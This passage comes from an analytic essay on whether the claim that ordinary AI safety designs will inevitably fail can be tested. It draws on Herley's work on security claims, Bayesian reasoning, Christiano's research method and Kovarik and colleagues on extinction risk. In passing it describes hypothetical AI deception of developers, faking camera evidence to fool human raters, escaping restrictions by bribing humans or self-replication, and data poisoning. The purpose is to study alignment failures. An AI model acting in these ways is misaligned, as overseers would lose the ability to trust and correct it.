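| "X is necessary" | No observation refutes this | No observation refutes this |

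The last row is the contrapositive of the strong claim. "Every design short of worst-case design will fail" is equivalent to "every design that will not fail is a worst-case design". Herley's second claim therefore applies, and no observation can refute the strong claim, though this does not show that it is false.

The problem is worse for AI than for passwords because the strong claim has no deadline and no upper limit on capability. If a customer closes a bank account after fifteen years without a break-in, nobody can guess its password any more, and we can say the password did its job. Retiring an AI system after fifteen years without incident would not settle the matter, since the strong claim also covers more capable systems that somebody might build to the same design.

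Herley's one assumption, that people can recognise bad outcomes, is also less likely to hold for AI. A customer usually notices when money disappears, but a capable AI system might conceal an exploit. Herley says that if people cannot recognise bad outcomes, every statement about outcomes becomes unfalsifiable. That would include the claim that worst-case design is sufficient.

The strong claim could also become impossible to refute if proponents classify designs by how they turn out. Suppose a design holds up for decades, and a proponent concludes that it must have been a worst-case design all along. The claim would then be true by definition and tell us nothing about which designs will fail. Herley makes the same point about passwords. People can define "secure" as "longer than six characters", but then they cannot infer that users of longer passwords will suffer fewer thefts. To avoid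 this, proponents have to classify a design by what its designers relied on, before anyone knows how it performs.

The ratchet also applies here. One group of researchers might worry about an AI acting without permission and require a human to approve every action. Another might worry about an AI manipulating people and require that no human decision affect what it does. Each rule might block the failure it was meant to prevent, but no design can satisfy both. If each group regards its own rule as necessary, they will conclude that safe AI is impossible, when they have shown only that their rules conflict.

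Herley's first claim does not apply to the graded claim. No part of the proof applies to the design rule, though the rule still needs some other justification.

### Attempts to escape the proof

Herley considers several ways to avoid his conclusion, such as replacing "safe" with a list of goals. We can test whether a system meets every goal on the list, but an attacker may do something that the list does not cover. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a picture-editing tool that Google released with its Android phone software in 2018. Users could crop a picture, perhaps to hide part of a credit card, and share the result. In 2023 researchers found that the tool had only marked the hidden part as cropped and had left the data in the file. Böhme calls a requirement like deleting the cropped data a "black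 swan property", because people learn of it only when somebody exploits its absence.

An alignment team could likewise define a safe model as one that passes 200 named tests. An exploit in a model that passed them all would show that the tests were insufficient. But nothing could show that any of the tests was unnecessary, since that would take a model that fails it and is known to be safe forever. The list would make the team's work easier to check, but the strong claim would still be just as hard to refute.

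Another escape is to consider what *can* happen instead of what *will* happen. Herley quotes the computer scientist F. B. Schneider, who wrote that a secure system "must defend against all possible attacks, including those unknown to the defender". This is very close to worst-case design. Herley accepts it as a definition but says it would be unfalsifiable as a claim. If bad outcomes cannot happen, they will not happen, so the systems that meet Schneider's standard are a subset of Y, and we cannot learn from a subset what every member of Y must have. We also cannot observe that something is impossible, so we have to prove it.

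A proof needs assumptions about the attacker, and Herley distinguishes two kinds. Cryptographers often assume that an attacker *cannot* do something, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. If that is wrong, a successful attack would expose the mistake. They may also assume that an attacker *can* do something, such as obtain a file of scrambled passwords. If that is wrong, nothing happens to reveal the mistake. Assumptions about what attackers cannot do help to prove that a defence is sufficient, but only assumptions about what they can do help to prove that it is necessary.

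The argument for worst-case design assumes that a capable enough system can find any loophole. A system's failure to find one doesn't refute this assumption, because the system may not have been capable enough. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test makes the most extreme version of the assumption. It may be a sensible test for designers, but a proof that starts from it cannot provide independent evidence that ordinary designs will fail.

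A critic could try to refute the strong claim by proving that an ordinary design is safe. This would be the equivalent of Mongin's three choices, except that the proof would apply to a model of the system and not to the system itself. Böhme describes the case of seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2013 Murray and colleagues proved that it kept information confidential, using 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. About four years later, the Spectre attack showed that small differences in a processor's timing could still leak secrets. Arbital's password program had the same kind of gap between what the proof covered and what the machine did. A proponent can always suspect another gap, sometimes reasonably, so even a good proof does not amount to an observed counterexample.

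The most promising way to make the claim refutable is to say that a security measure improves outcomes, rather than that it is necessary. Its supporters can then compare people who use the measure with people who do not. Fewer thefts among the users would support the claim and more would refute it, but a difficulty arises if the two groups do equally well.

When a security measure makes no observed difference, supporters can offer several explanations, and Herley grants that they can be good ones. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may have left one weakness alone because another was easier to exploit. Or the attack may be too rare to show up. If one user in a million falls victim each year, a group of a million unprotected users will have no victims in about 37 percent of years, so a year without a difference would be only weak evidence against the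 measure. But if supporters will never accept a lack of difference as evidence against the measure, their claim is as unfalsifiable as a claim of necessity.

### Replies from security researchers

Bruce Schneier, from whom Yudkowsky took the phrase "security mindset", called the conclusion "both true and not true" in his Schneier on Security post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). He agreed about the ratchet, and said it is easier to demand that every airline passenger take off their shoes than to argue that they can keep them on. But he thought people can still estimate what each measure costs and how much good it does, even if this is "more of an art than a science". Herley replied in the comments that he agreed and wished people did this more often. He added that they also need to decide when a lack of observed improvement means a measure is a waste.

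One of Schneier's readers described a case where companies relaxed a precaution, contrary to the ratchet. When self-spreading worms were common, companies applied patches almost overnight for the flaws that let worms spread. Attackers later turned to making money, worms became rarer, and companies began patching the same kind of flaw on their regular schedule. This does not contradict Herley's proof, since nobody showed that overnight patching had been unnecessary. The companies relied on an estimate of how likely an attack was, which evidence could raise or lower. The example therefore supports replacing the strong claim with the graded claim.

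Another reader objected that Herley had ignored formal verification, which can guarantee that a program is free of certain flaws. Herley answered that such guarantees are real, but that nobody can falsify the claim that every program needs them. He thought this mattered much more when two billion users have to do something repeatedly than when a developer verifies a program once.

Another defence is that ordinary standards of evidence do not suit a field with an intelligent opponent, an argument that recalls Yudkowsky's contrast between bridges and ciphers. Herley and van Oorschot answered in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) that armies and living organisms also have to survive adversaries, and that unscientific fields often claim to be special cases. Their answer is right but incomplete. An opponent who adapts is a good reason to give less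 weight to a record without failures, but it does not excuse anyone from saying what evidence would change their mind.

Their survey also contains a case that limits the force of Herley's proof. In the late 1970s Morris and Thompson recommended that passwords include capital letters, digits and special characters. They assumed this would lead people to choose random-looking strings, and many organisations made the advice compulsory. Researchers eventually measured what people did and found that the rules did not have this effect. Herley said in a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, that the mistake had taken decades to discover because people had relied on unfalsifiable claims.

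The researchers tested the reason for requiring special characters in passwords, which was a prediction about how people would behave, and the prediction turned out to be wrong. They did not find a password that was secure without special characters, which Herley had shown to be impossible. Someone could still insist that special characters are necessary, but would need a new argument.

Popper had allowed for something similar when he wrote that an existential statement is unfalsifiable only in isolation, and that it can add to the testable content of a theory it belongs to. His example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties from his theory of the atom, so chemists knew what to look for. The strong claim also belongs to a theory, the one behind Arbital's heroin story. If systems that search harder turned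 out to move to new loopholes no more often than others, the strong claim would still not be logically refuted, but it would lose much of its support.

Böhme gives a more ambitious reply to Herley and van Oorschot, who had stressed that a proof about a mathematical model can never guarantee anything about a real system. He agrees, but argues that researchers can bring the model and the system closer together by repeating three steps: finding a way to break a system despite its defences, repairing both the system and the method that failed to catch the flaw, and looking for the next flaw. He compares security tools to a fishing net. Some fish will always slip through, but the fishermen can learn from each one how to improve the net.

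Böhme accepts part of the strong claim. He says we must assume that exploitable flaws exist in "any sufficiently large software system", and he points to a 2024 hacking contest where one person, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. "Sufficiently large" is as elastic as "capable enough", so Herley's objection applies to Böhme's statement too. But Böhme recommends finding and repairing flaws indefinitely, while Yudkowsky wants a design that does not depend on finding them. The existence of loopholes therefore cannot by itself settle the argument for worst-case design, which also depends on whether people would survive the first serious exploit and be able to repair the system afterwards, as they can with a browser.

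Under Böhme's method, defences also still ratchet up, because each successful attack leads to another repair and the three steps include no rule for when to remove an old defence.

### Stating the conditions

Herley's own remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. Its supporters have to agree in advance that if those conditions hold and they see no difference, the measure does not help under those conditions. With lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks. "More people survive a sinking if the ship has lifeboats" is a claim that accident records could contradict. In Herley's notation, the testable form is

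Outcome(X | conditions) > Outcome(not X | conditions),

where X is the measure and the outcome is something that people can count.

To be refutable, a claim has to compare results that people can observe, and adding conditions does not always achieve this. "Under these conditions, a bad outcome *will* occur without X" still has no deadline, so the fact that the outcome has not yet occurred does not refute it. If "will" is changed to "can", the claim means only that whatever X does not prevent remains possible.

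A proponent of worst-case design could make such a comparison. They might predict that among AI agents above a stated score on a named test, those whose safety depends on a filter catching every bad request will suffer at least twice as many exploits in a year as those without access to anything dangerous. If the two groups did equally well, the prediction would have failed. This is much less than the strong claim, because it covers two kinds of design and one year instead of every design forever. In exchange, the proponent could learn something from the result. (How to choose the level of capability is a further problem.)

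The claim's conditions also have to be specific enough to check. Herley warns against "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can convincingly show that an attacker was motivated enough. If a system without the security measure survives, critics can always say that a more determined attacker would have broken in. In his reply to Schneier, Herley wrote that if the phrase can override the lack of any improvement, "it's hard to make progress". "Given a sufficiently capable system" has the same problem, because critics can always say that a more capable system would have found a loophole.

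## If the claim cannot be refuted, does that count against it?

Herley's proof shows that no observation can refute the strong claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Popper wanted a way to tell science from pseudo-science, and he distinguished this from the problem of telling when a theory is true, since "pseudo-science may happen to stumble on the truth".

The philosopher of science John Norton discusses atomism in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. For most of the theory's history, its supporters had to say that atoms were far too small to detect, which made it unfalsifiable. Norton thinks people were right to worry about this, but that it would have been "ham-fisted" to class atoms with the invisible spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualism.

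The AI researcher Vojta Kovarik once asked online for more examples of true claims that people in some situation could not have tested. One person cited the widely held view that all distant galaxies will have faded from sight in about 100 billion years. Astronomers living then would see a single galaxy and could not test by observation the true claim that billions of others exist. Kovarik's own example was Newton's theory of gravity, for people who had spent their whole lives in a bunker and knew only that things fall down. A reader objected that the bunker dwellers could do the Cavendish experiment, which measures the pull between heavy balls in a laboratory. They would be wrong to call Newton's theory untestable just because they hadn't thought of the test.

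### The Ponzi scheme

Yudkowsky answered the charge of unfalsifiability in a 2024 dialogue, *"Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology*. A spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated points out that everyone who withdrew their money from Bernie Bankman's fund after two years got back 144 percent of it. The spokesperson concludes that the next investors will get the same return, and calls this a purely empirical prediction that needs no theory.

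An epistemologist replies that past and future payments are different facts, and that predicting future payments from past ones requires a theory. Bankman may be investing wisely and earning 20 percent a year, or he may be paying early investors with later investors' money to attract more. Nobody has observed whether he is honest, and the payments so far fit both explanations.

The spokesperson then asks whether the fund is certain to collapse within two years. The epistemologist can't promise that, so the spokesperson objects that the fraud theory is unfalsifiable, whereas "you will be repaid" is a bold prediction that could fail. The epistemologist answers with a coin. If you say that a coin always lands heads and I say that it is fair, one toss has a 50 percent chance of refuting you and no chance of refuting me, but that is no reason to believe that coins always land heads.

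The coin example is correct, and no toss can refute the fair-coin theory, but a few tosses can make it very hard to believe. The theory gives heads a probability of one half, while the rival theory gives it a probability of 1. Each head therefore doubles the odds in favour of the rival, and ten heads in a row multiply them by 1,024.

The same is true of the fraud theory if it states how likely a fraud is to keep paying. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that Bankman is a fraud, and you think that a fraud has an even chance of lasting another two years and that an honest fund would certainly pay. One more round of payments should bring you down to 82 percent, and three rounds to 53 percent. The strong claim gives no such probability. It resembles a warning that the fund will go bust some day, which no round of payments has to weaken.

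A scientist in the dialogue feels that "it will pay again" is still the more empirical prediction. The epistemologist asks whether the fund will also pay after a nuclear war. The scientist thinks not, and so is already relying on a theory about when the past stops being a guide. The epistemologist grants that the simplest extrapolation is right for something like the mass of the electron, where nobody knows of an underlying cause that might change. But a fund's payments depend on its balance sheet, and an AI system's behaviour also has underlying causes that might change. The good conduct of today's models therefore supports a forecast about much more capable ones only through some theory of why they behave well.

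That holds for pessimistic forecasts too, and the dialogue gives little reason to prefer the pessimistic theory. People distrust funds like Bankman's because steady returns of 20 percent are extremely rare and many earlier schemes have collapsed, but nobody has a comparable record of superintelligent AIs. When the scientist says that the most complicated reasoning can't always be right either, the epistemologist answers only that the two sides have to debate how the world probably is.

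Readers later disputed whether anyone argues like the spokesperson. One suggested Barnett and colleagues. Another answered that they do engage with the opposing theory, since they test the idea of alien drives against recorded misbehaviour. This second reader objected that some of the misbehaviour is quite alien, but noted that a lecture on unobserved causes would not answer their argument. The second reader was right, because Barnett and colleagues accept that the causes are hidden and disagree with their opponents about which ones the evidence favours.

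### Is the denial unfalsifiable too?

In the discussion of Kovarik's question, one reader argued that if a claim is unfalsifiable, so is its denial, and that unfalsifiability can't be evidence against both. The probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100 percent, so nothing can lower both.

Some claims can be refuted, contrary to the question's premise. In Popper's raven example, a fruitless search can't refute the claim that a white raven exists, but finding one refutes the claim that there are none.

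The strong claim cannot be refuted, but its denial, that some ordinary design will hold forever, is just as hard to refute. One of the two must be true, so at least one unfalsifiable statement about AI safety is true. Many critics make a narrower claim, such as that a particular product will be safe next year. Unlike proponents of the strong claim, they risk being proved wrong, so they deserve credit if they turn out to be right.

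A participant in the thread under Barnett's 2024 comment went further, arguing that "unfalsifiable" only makes sense when describing two theories that make the same predictions. On this view, MIRI's theory and its rivals make the same predictions until it is almost too late, which is unfortunate for everyone but doesn't count against MIRI's theory. Another participant gave the counterexample "Jesus will come again". His return tomorrow would refute the denial of this claim, but an ordinary day would refute neither the claim nor its denial. The reply was that an ordinary day is slight evidence against the claim, and that such evidence accumulates.

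Evidence from ordinary days accumulates against the claim only if the claim sets a minimum daily chance of the predicted event. If that chance is one in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary days (about 27 years) would cut the odds of the claim to 37 percent of their starting value. A believer who sets no minimum can keep postponing the expected date, just as a proponent of the strong claim can keep raising the expected level of capability.

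The philosopher Elliott Sober defends a comparative view of evidence in more detail in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*. He argues that when hypotheses assign probabilities to observations without entailing them, an observation can favour one hypothesis over another but cannot count for or against a hypothesis considered alone. A hypothesis also does not become improbable just because it made what happened very improbable. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a chance of about one in 10^30, yet one of those sequences has to occur.

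Sober's view still allows him to reject weak theories, such as intelligent design, the idea that an intelligent cause produced some features of living things. In *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* (2007), he finds problems with the standard complaint that this idea is unfalsifiable, and he replaces Popper's criterion with another conception of testability. He still concludes that intelligent design is no serious alternative to evolutionary theory.

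### Confidence has to come from somewhere

Another reader of Kovarik's question suggested that the suspicious thing is high confidence in a claim that nobody can check in practice. Kovarik agreed. He thought distrust of unfalsifiable claims was often a sensible defence against motivated reasoning and conspiracy theories, but complained that many scientists use it as a reason to stop listening.

A rule of probability shows when the confidence is illegitimate. Yudkowsky named it in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation that you may or may not make. Then

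P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E),

where P(H | E) is the probability you should give H after observing E. In words, your present confidence must equal the average of your possible later confidences, weighted by how likely each one is. If observing E would raise your confidence, failing to observe it has to lower it.

Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The court took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, because witches try to seem virtuous. It treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Any one of these inferences might sound reasonable on its own, but together they break the rule, because the court would have grown more confident of guilt whatever the accused did.

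In the thread under Barnett's comment, a participant applied the rule to MIRI, whose researchers seemed to have grown more confident over the years. If their increased confidence was justified, they must have observed something that was more likely if their theory was true than if it was false. They could then have observed something else that made them less confident, so their theory had been testable all along. The participant found it odd that MIRI's sympathisers tended to deny this.

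One reply was that people can learn without observing anything, as a mathematician does by proving a theorem overnight. This is fair, since a new argument can change a reasonable person's mind, but we still have to judge whether the argument is good. Another participant listed what had made them more pessimistic, including flaws in other people's alignment plans and the failure of their own attempts. From this they predicted that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. This is a real prediction, but it is about researchers, and someone who expects AI to be safe without such a theory could also make it.

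### A worked example

Suppose you give a 30 percent probability to the hypothesis that patching a certain AI agent only moves it to a neighbouring loophole, as in Arbital's heroin story, and 70 percent to the rival hypothesis that the patch solves the problem. Your odds are 3 to 7. To update on an observation, you multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is if the first hypothesis is true than if the rival is. The probabilities in this table are invented.

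| Observation after the patch | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Your new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does its routine work well | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |
| Testers find a neighbouring exploit within a month | 75% | 25% | 3 | 56% |
| Testers search for a month and find none | 25% | 75% | 1/3 | 12.5% |

Good routine work is not evidence either way, because it is equally likely under both hypotheses. Finding a neighbouring exploit changes the odds to 9 to 7, or 56.25 percent, and a fruitless search changes them to 1 to 7, or 12.5 percent. Before the search, the probability of finding an exploit is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 40 percent. The weighted average of the two possible conclusions is therefore 0.4 × 56.25 + 0.6 × 12.5 = 30 percent, the same as the starting probability.

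Suppose a proponent's confidence would rise from 30 to 56 percent if testers found an exploit but stay at 30 percent if they didn't. The proponent's expected confidence after the test is then 40.5 percent. That can't be right, because it means the proponent expects to become more confident just because somebody runs a test.

As AI alignment researcher Abram Demski explains in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), the two changes don't have to be equal in size, because a small, likely change in one direction can balance a large, unlikely change in the other. Suppose a much weaker search would find a neighbouring exploit 3 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 percent of the time if it is false. Finding one still raises your probability from 30 percent to 56 percent, but finding none lowers it only to 29.6 percent. Proponents may therefore be right to give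 little weight to a clean result from a weak test. But they can't dismiss every clean result while treating every exploit as important, because the small reductions add up over many tests.

Demski also warns against dismissing a test because it can never give the opposite answer. When he checks whether he is dreaming, he reliably concludes that he is awake, although he can't run the check while asleep. The rule compares making an observation with not making it, so it doesn't require that anyone be able to observe the opposite. An exploit can therefore be strong evidence that a design is unsafe even though no observation could show that the design has no loopholes.

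The strong claim doesn't supply the probabilities that the table needs. A proponent can say that each possible result in a given period is as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Then no result should change their confidence, which has to come entirely from the argument for the claim. If they instead count exploits as support, they are saying that exploits in that period are more likely if the claim is true, so a period without any must count at least slightly against it.

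### A risk that science may not be able to see

If confidence has to come from argument, researchers need some way to check the argument. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a formal model would need to check it. They started from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their weak "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will lead to human extinction. It is weak because it leaves open how much optimisation this would take and whether anyone could achieve it. "To the extreme" therefore plays the same role as "capable enough" in the strong claim.

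The argument they examine has four steps. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in terms of physics. An agent with a badly specified goal will have reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources. Humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption would kill them. And restrictions on the agent will fail if it is powerful enough.

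Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It might promise power to a human in return for help, build a second robot out of its own parts, or rub out the chalk. It might also discover an unknown way to manipulate its overseer, which would be an unforeseen loophole in Yudkowsky's sense.

They explain their method with an example in which Alice aims a rocket straight at the Moon and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A crude diagram with a moving Moon might help them settle the argument, but one with a stationary Moon can't, however accurate it is in other ways. Similarly, to help evaluate a step of the extinction argument, a model has to include whatever that step depends on.

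| A model must | An example that falls short |
|---|---|
| Be an attempt at a reasonably accurate picture of the thing studied | Chess, as a model of war between two medieval kingdoms |
| Build things people care about out of simpler parts | A model in which the agent's two actions are "help" and "harm" |
| Let the agent alter or dismantle almost anything | An online conference space full of inert furniture |
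| Include outcomes that stand for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash |
| Offer at least one way round restrictions | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

Four features can satisfy the last condition. The model may contain other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly, it may let the agent copy itself, it may place all restrictions inside the world where the agent can tamper with them, or it may contain effects that the agent's designer didn't know about. The conditions are necessary, but a model could meet them all and still be useless.

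For a rigorous proof, experts would also need to find the agent's near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker. The real world meets all the other conditions but not this one, and each condition makes a model harder to solve, so a rigorous proof may be out of reach. Experiments might require researchers to build ever more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the danger is real. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to assess the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not the risk exists, and they take no position on whether it does.

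Their conclusion is rightly tentative. They show that a good model needs certain features, but they only suggest that a model with all those features would be too complex to solve. They also leave open the possibility of splitting the question into smaller ones and studying each with a manageable model.

The claim about loopholes is easier to study than the claim about extinction, because a model of it doesn't need an outcome that represents human extinction. The boat-racing game that fails the extinction condition still contains a well-known loophole, in which an AI steers the boat in circles. Kovarik and colleagues count this as a limited case of effects unknown to the designer. Researchers can study such cases without endangering anyone, but they can't use them to study the limit of unbounded capability, where the strong claim goes furthest.

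### What a critic may conclude

A critic who has shown that the strong claim is unfalsifiable can refuse to give it credit for surviving tests, since no test could have refuted it. The critic can also demand an argument from anyone who is highly confident in the claim, and look for that argument's weakest premise. But the critic can't infer that ordinary designs are safe. Someone who gives the strong claim a 30 percent probability and then learns that no experiment could refute it has learned nothing about AI systems, and so has no reason to lower the probability to 5 percent or raise it to 95.

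People who believe the claim because they trust someone else's judgement are an exception. Demski points out that people can have good reasons that they can't put into words, but adds that listeners don't have to take every such claim seriously. If an expert could have made checkable predictions but avoided doing so, people who relied on that expert should become less confident. The participant who defended MIRI under Barnett's comment accepted this standard and judged MIRI more willing than the average intellectual to make specific predictions and bets, but less willing than some other people who work on AI risk.

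## Can worst-case design be defended as an engineering rule instead of a prediction?

A proponent who can't justify a confident prediction can drop it and keep the design rule, which is to build as if a capable system will find any loophole. Observations can't refute this rule because it is advice, but whether it is good advice depends on facts.

### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky's version of the rule, Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks programmers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the code would then cause a disaster, only the AI's limited knowledge and power are preventing one. The article recommends treating this as a bug, however unlikely the scenario.

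An AI doesn't have to use unlimited power well to pass, because it may also fail safely, for example by suspending itself. The article also favors listing permitted plans over listing forbidden ones. A list of forbidden plans covers only the bad plans its designers can think of, and a sudden gain in power opens up many others. If the AI may use only the kinds of plan its users have approved, the new options stay unused until somebody approves them.

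The defense relies mostly on a comparison with NASA's space probe. The engineers would fix a software crash that could happen only if seven planets lined up, because they control the code and have no reason to keep a version they know can crash. The crash also suggests that the program mishandles some more general case, of which the planets are only the example somebody noticed.

Arbital backs up this second point with a story about email. Companies used to send automatic messages from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, because they thought any replies would be harmless. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies and bounced messages, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The story shows that an apparently harmless oddity can be dangerous, but not how often this happens. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system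 built for security, treat every crash as a security flaw instead of guessing which ones are dangerous.

The AI case is stronger than the NASA case in one way, because astronomers can calculate when planets will line up, while Arbital doubts that anyone can put a reliable upper limit on the power of an advanced AI. But it is much weaker in another way, because NASA's programmers know how to write code that doesn't crash. Arbital asks "Why not write different code instead?", but the developers of a modern AI system may not know what to write, and neither may anyone else.

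The test allows other safeguards. Designers should first assume that every outside barrier will fail, and build an AI that stays harmless without them. Then they should assume that the design has failed, and add barriers such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The order matters to Yudkowsky because he doesn't want an AI to search for ways to hurt people, even if the search is sure to find nothing. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares building an AI that does search for them, and then adding barriers to stop it, to building a toaster with a heating element and then adding a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

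An AI that would be safe with unlimited power may still be dangerous with less. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) lists three requirements that Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had set for alignment methods. A method should keep working as the AI becomes more capable, keep working if the AI is imperfect, and not depend on the AI's parts being equally capable. The omnipotence test covers only the first.

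Suppose an AI predicts which actions people would approve of and takes only those. With perfect knowledge its predictions are always right, so it passes the test. A weaker version makes mistakes, and if it bases some predictions on others, the mistakes can multiply until it pursues something nobody wanted. So the most capable system is not always the worst case. Garrabrant also accepted that developers might have to rely on systems that do not meet these requirements, and would then need to be careful not to push them too far.

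### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) turns the rule into a way of doing research. He calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Most techniques for preventing this depend on what neural networks learn, and on how that changes as they grow. Christiano wants a training method that works however those facts turn out. He alternates between thinking of a promising method and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or one too expensive to compete. If he finds one, he improves or replaces the method.

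In his first example, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they can't see, then uses that influence to make the cameras show faked scenes that look better than any real outcome. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain. He rejects the method anyway, because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

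Next he considers giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. But the AI may know things that the assistants cannot extract, such as what a computer outside the cameras' view is doing. The raters would again be unable to tell real success from faked success.

A third method searches for models of the world that humans can understand. In Christiano's first story of how this method could fail, an AI simulated the world atom by atom, including the computer running the simulation. That story turned out to be impossible, because no computer can simulate itself in that much detail. He then changed the story so that the AI used a simpler model that was still alien to humans, and the method could still fail.

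This example shows that a failure story can be wrong. Anyone can say of any method that the AI will meet a situation nobody considered and then kill everyone. If that were enough to reject a method, no method could pass, and the rule would have the same fault as the strong claim. Christiano tries to prevent this by adding details to a failure story until it either holds together or contradicts something. When a story fails, he states the assumption that ruled it out.

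He admits that "plausible story" is still very imprecise. A commenter pointed out that researchers would have to guard against everything physically possible under a loose standard of plausibility, but only against likely failures under a strict one. Two careful people could therefore apply the rule to the same method and disagree about whether it passes.

Christiano thinks that assuming the worst could make some research easier. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use simple, extreme examples, since the method has to work for those too. A method that survives a wide range of failure stories has a good chance of working on future AI systems that nobody can yet describe.

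Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50 percent, and said the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Such a strategy would still fall short of worst-case design. He expected it to be supported by convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to think of a failure story, rather than by a proof of safety. Those attempts would miss any loophole that nobody can imagine, the kind that worries Yudkowsky most.

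His aim is also narrower. He offers his method as a way to prevent deliberate deception, not as a way to close every loophole. In the comments he compared egregious misalignment to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes the computer log every keystroke and send the log to a stranger. He thought programmers should be able to prevent this whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. But he added that few failures are so clearly different from what people want that we can hope to avoid them in the worst case. For example, he thought it would be hard to ensure that an AI never breaks any law.

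A researcher can follow the rule without making the prediction, as Christiano does. He looks for methods that survive the worst case even though he thinks less careful methods may be enough. In the same discussion, he told a more pessimistic critic that "winging it" was much more likely to work for long enough that early AI systems would have changed the situation completely.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

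People assume the worst for different reasons, and Buck Shlegeris (2021) argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that they often confuse these reasons. Mary Phuong, who commented on his draft, suggested asking when you should believe that things will go badly and, separately, when you should concentrate on the cases where they do. You can have a good reason to concentrate on bad cases without predicting that they will happen.

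Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they know that usually nobody is listening. They do this because a method that keeps messages private under this assumption will also work when the eavesdropper hears less, whereas a method that relies on nobody listening may fail when someone is. If no method works, they learn that they have to keep eavesdroppers off the line instead. The same reasoning supports Christiano's search, provided the pessimistic assumptions don't make the problem impossible.

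Another reason is that many small risks can add up. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data. But he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1 percent chance (an invented figure), the chance of at least one happening would be about 63 percent. It could then be worth preventing each one, even though anyone who predicted a particular one would almost certainly be wrong.

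Shlegeris also considers where extra work does the most good. If the probability of disaster, P, falls along a logistic (S-shaped) curve as alignment research progresses, the slope is proportional to P(1 − P). This product is 0.25 when P is 50 percent and about 0.01 when P is 1 or 99 percent, so the same progress reduces P about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at either extreme.

This argument for pessimistic assumptions therefore works for optimists, who should prepare for situations worse than they expect, but not for people who already think disaster is likely, who should prepare for situations better than they expect. Yudkowsky's security professional reasoned in the second way about the drone company, whose chances were too poor for good advice to make much difference.

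### Does the rule contain a hidden prediction?

Herley anticipated the move from prediction to advice, writing that relabelling security claims as suggestions, best practices or recommendations "is simply to make no claim at ...". A US government team had called its password advice "tips", and a well-known web security project had called its own "best practices". He could find no organisation that supported such advice with evidence of better outcomes.

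He is right that calling something a recommendation doesn't justify it. No observation can refute arbitrary advice either, such as "train every model on a Tuesday." Proponents of worst-case design do give reasons, but those reasons depend on the claims that their designs fail less often than the alternatives, or do less damage when they fail, and that this improvement outweighs the drawbacks.

A commenter under Arbital's article on the omnipotence test, whom a later reply calls Paul (presumably Christiano), made a related objection. Some AI designs combine several systems, such as one that suggests plans and another that looks for faults in them. The commenter asked whether such a design has to remain safe even if one system becomes omniscient and the others don't. The commenter thought this would be nice but ambitious, and didn't expect large gaps in capability to open up unnoticed. The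 value of designing for such gaps therefore "seems to depend on an empirical claim about the plausibility of big differentials".

The commenter anticipated the reply that if a design fails when the gap is large enough, nobody should trust the real gap to be small enough. The commenter didn't find this convincing when engineers can say fairly precisely how small the gap has to be.

Yudkowsky replied that a system which becomes unsafe when one part gets too far ahead of the others is a bad system. He said its designers should have made it detect the gap and then limit the stronger part, suspend itself or fail safely in some other way. He asked what would keep the system safe otherwise. A third participant pointed out that Paul had said the scenario was unlikely, not that it was safe.

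If detecting a gap and shutting the system down takes little effort, designers should do it without first settling how likely gaps are, and Yudkowsky's answer succeeds. But his answer doesn't show that it takes little effort for every kind of gap. Relying on the detector also means assuming that it can correctly measure a part far more capable than anything its designers have tested. Researchers can at least partly check the commenter's claim by measuring the gaps between components of existing systems and how quickly those gaps change.

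### Is anything searching for the loopholes?

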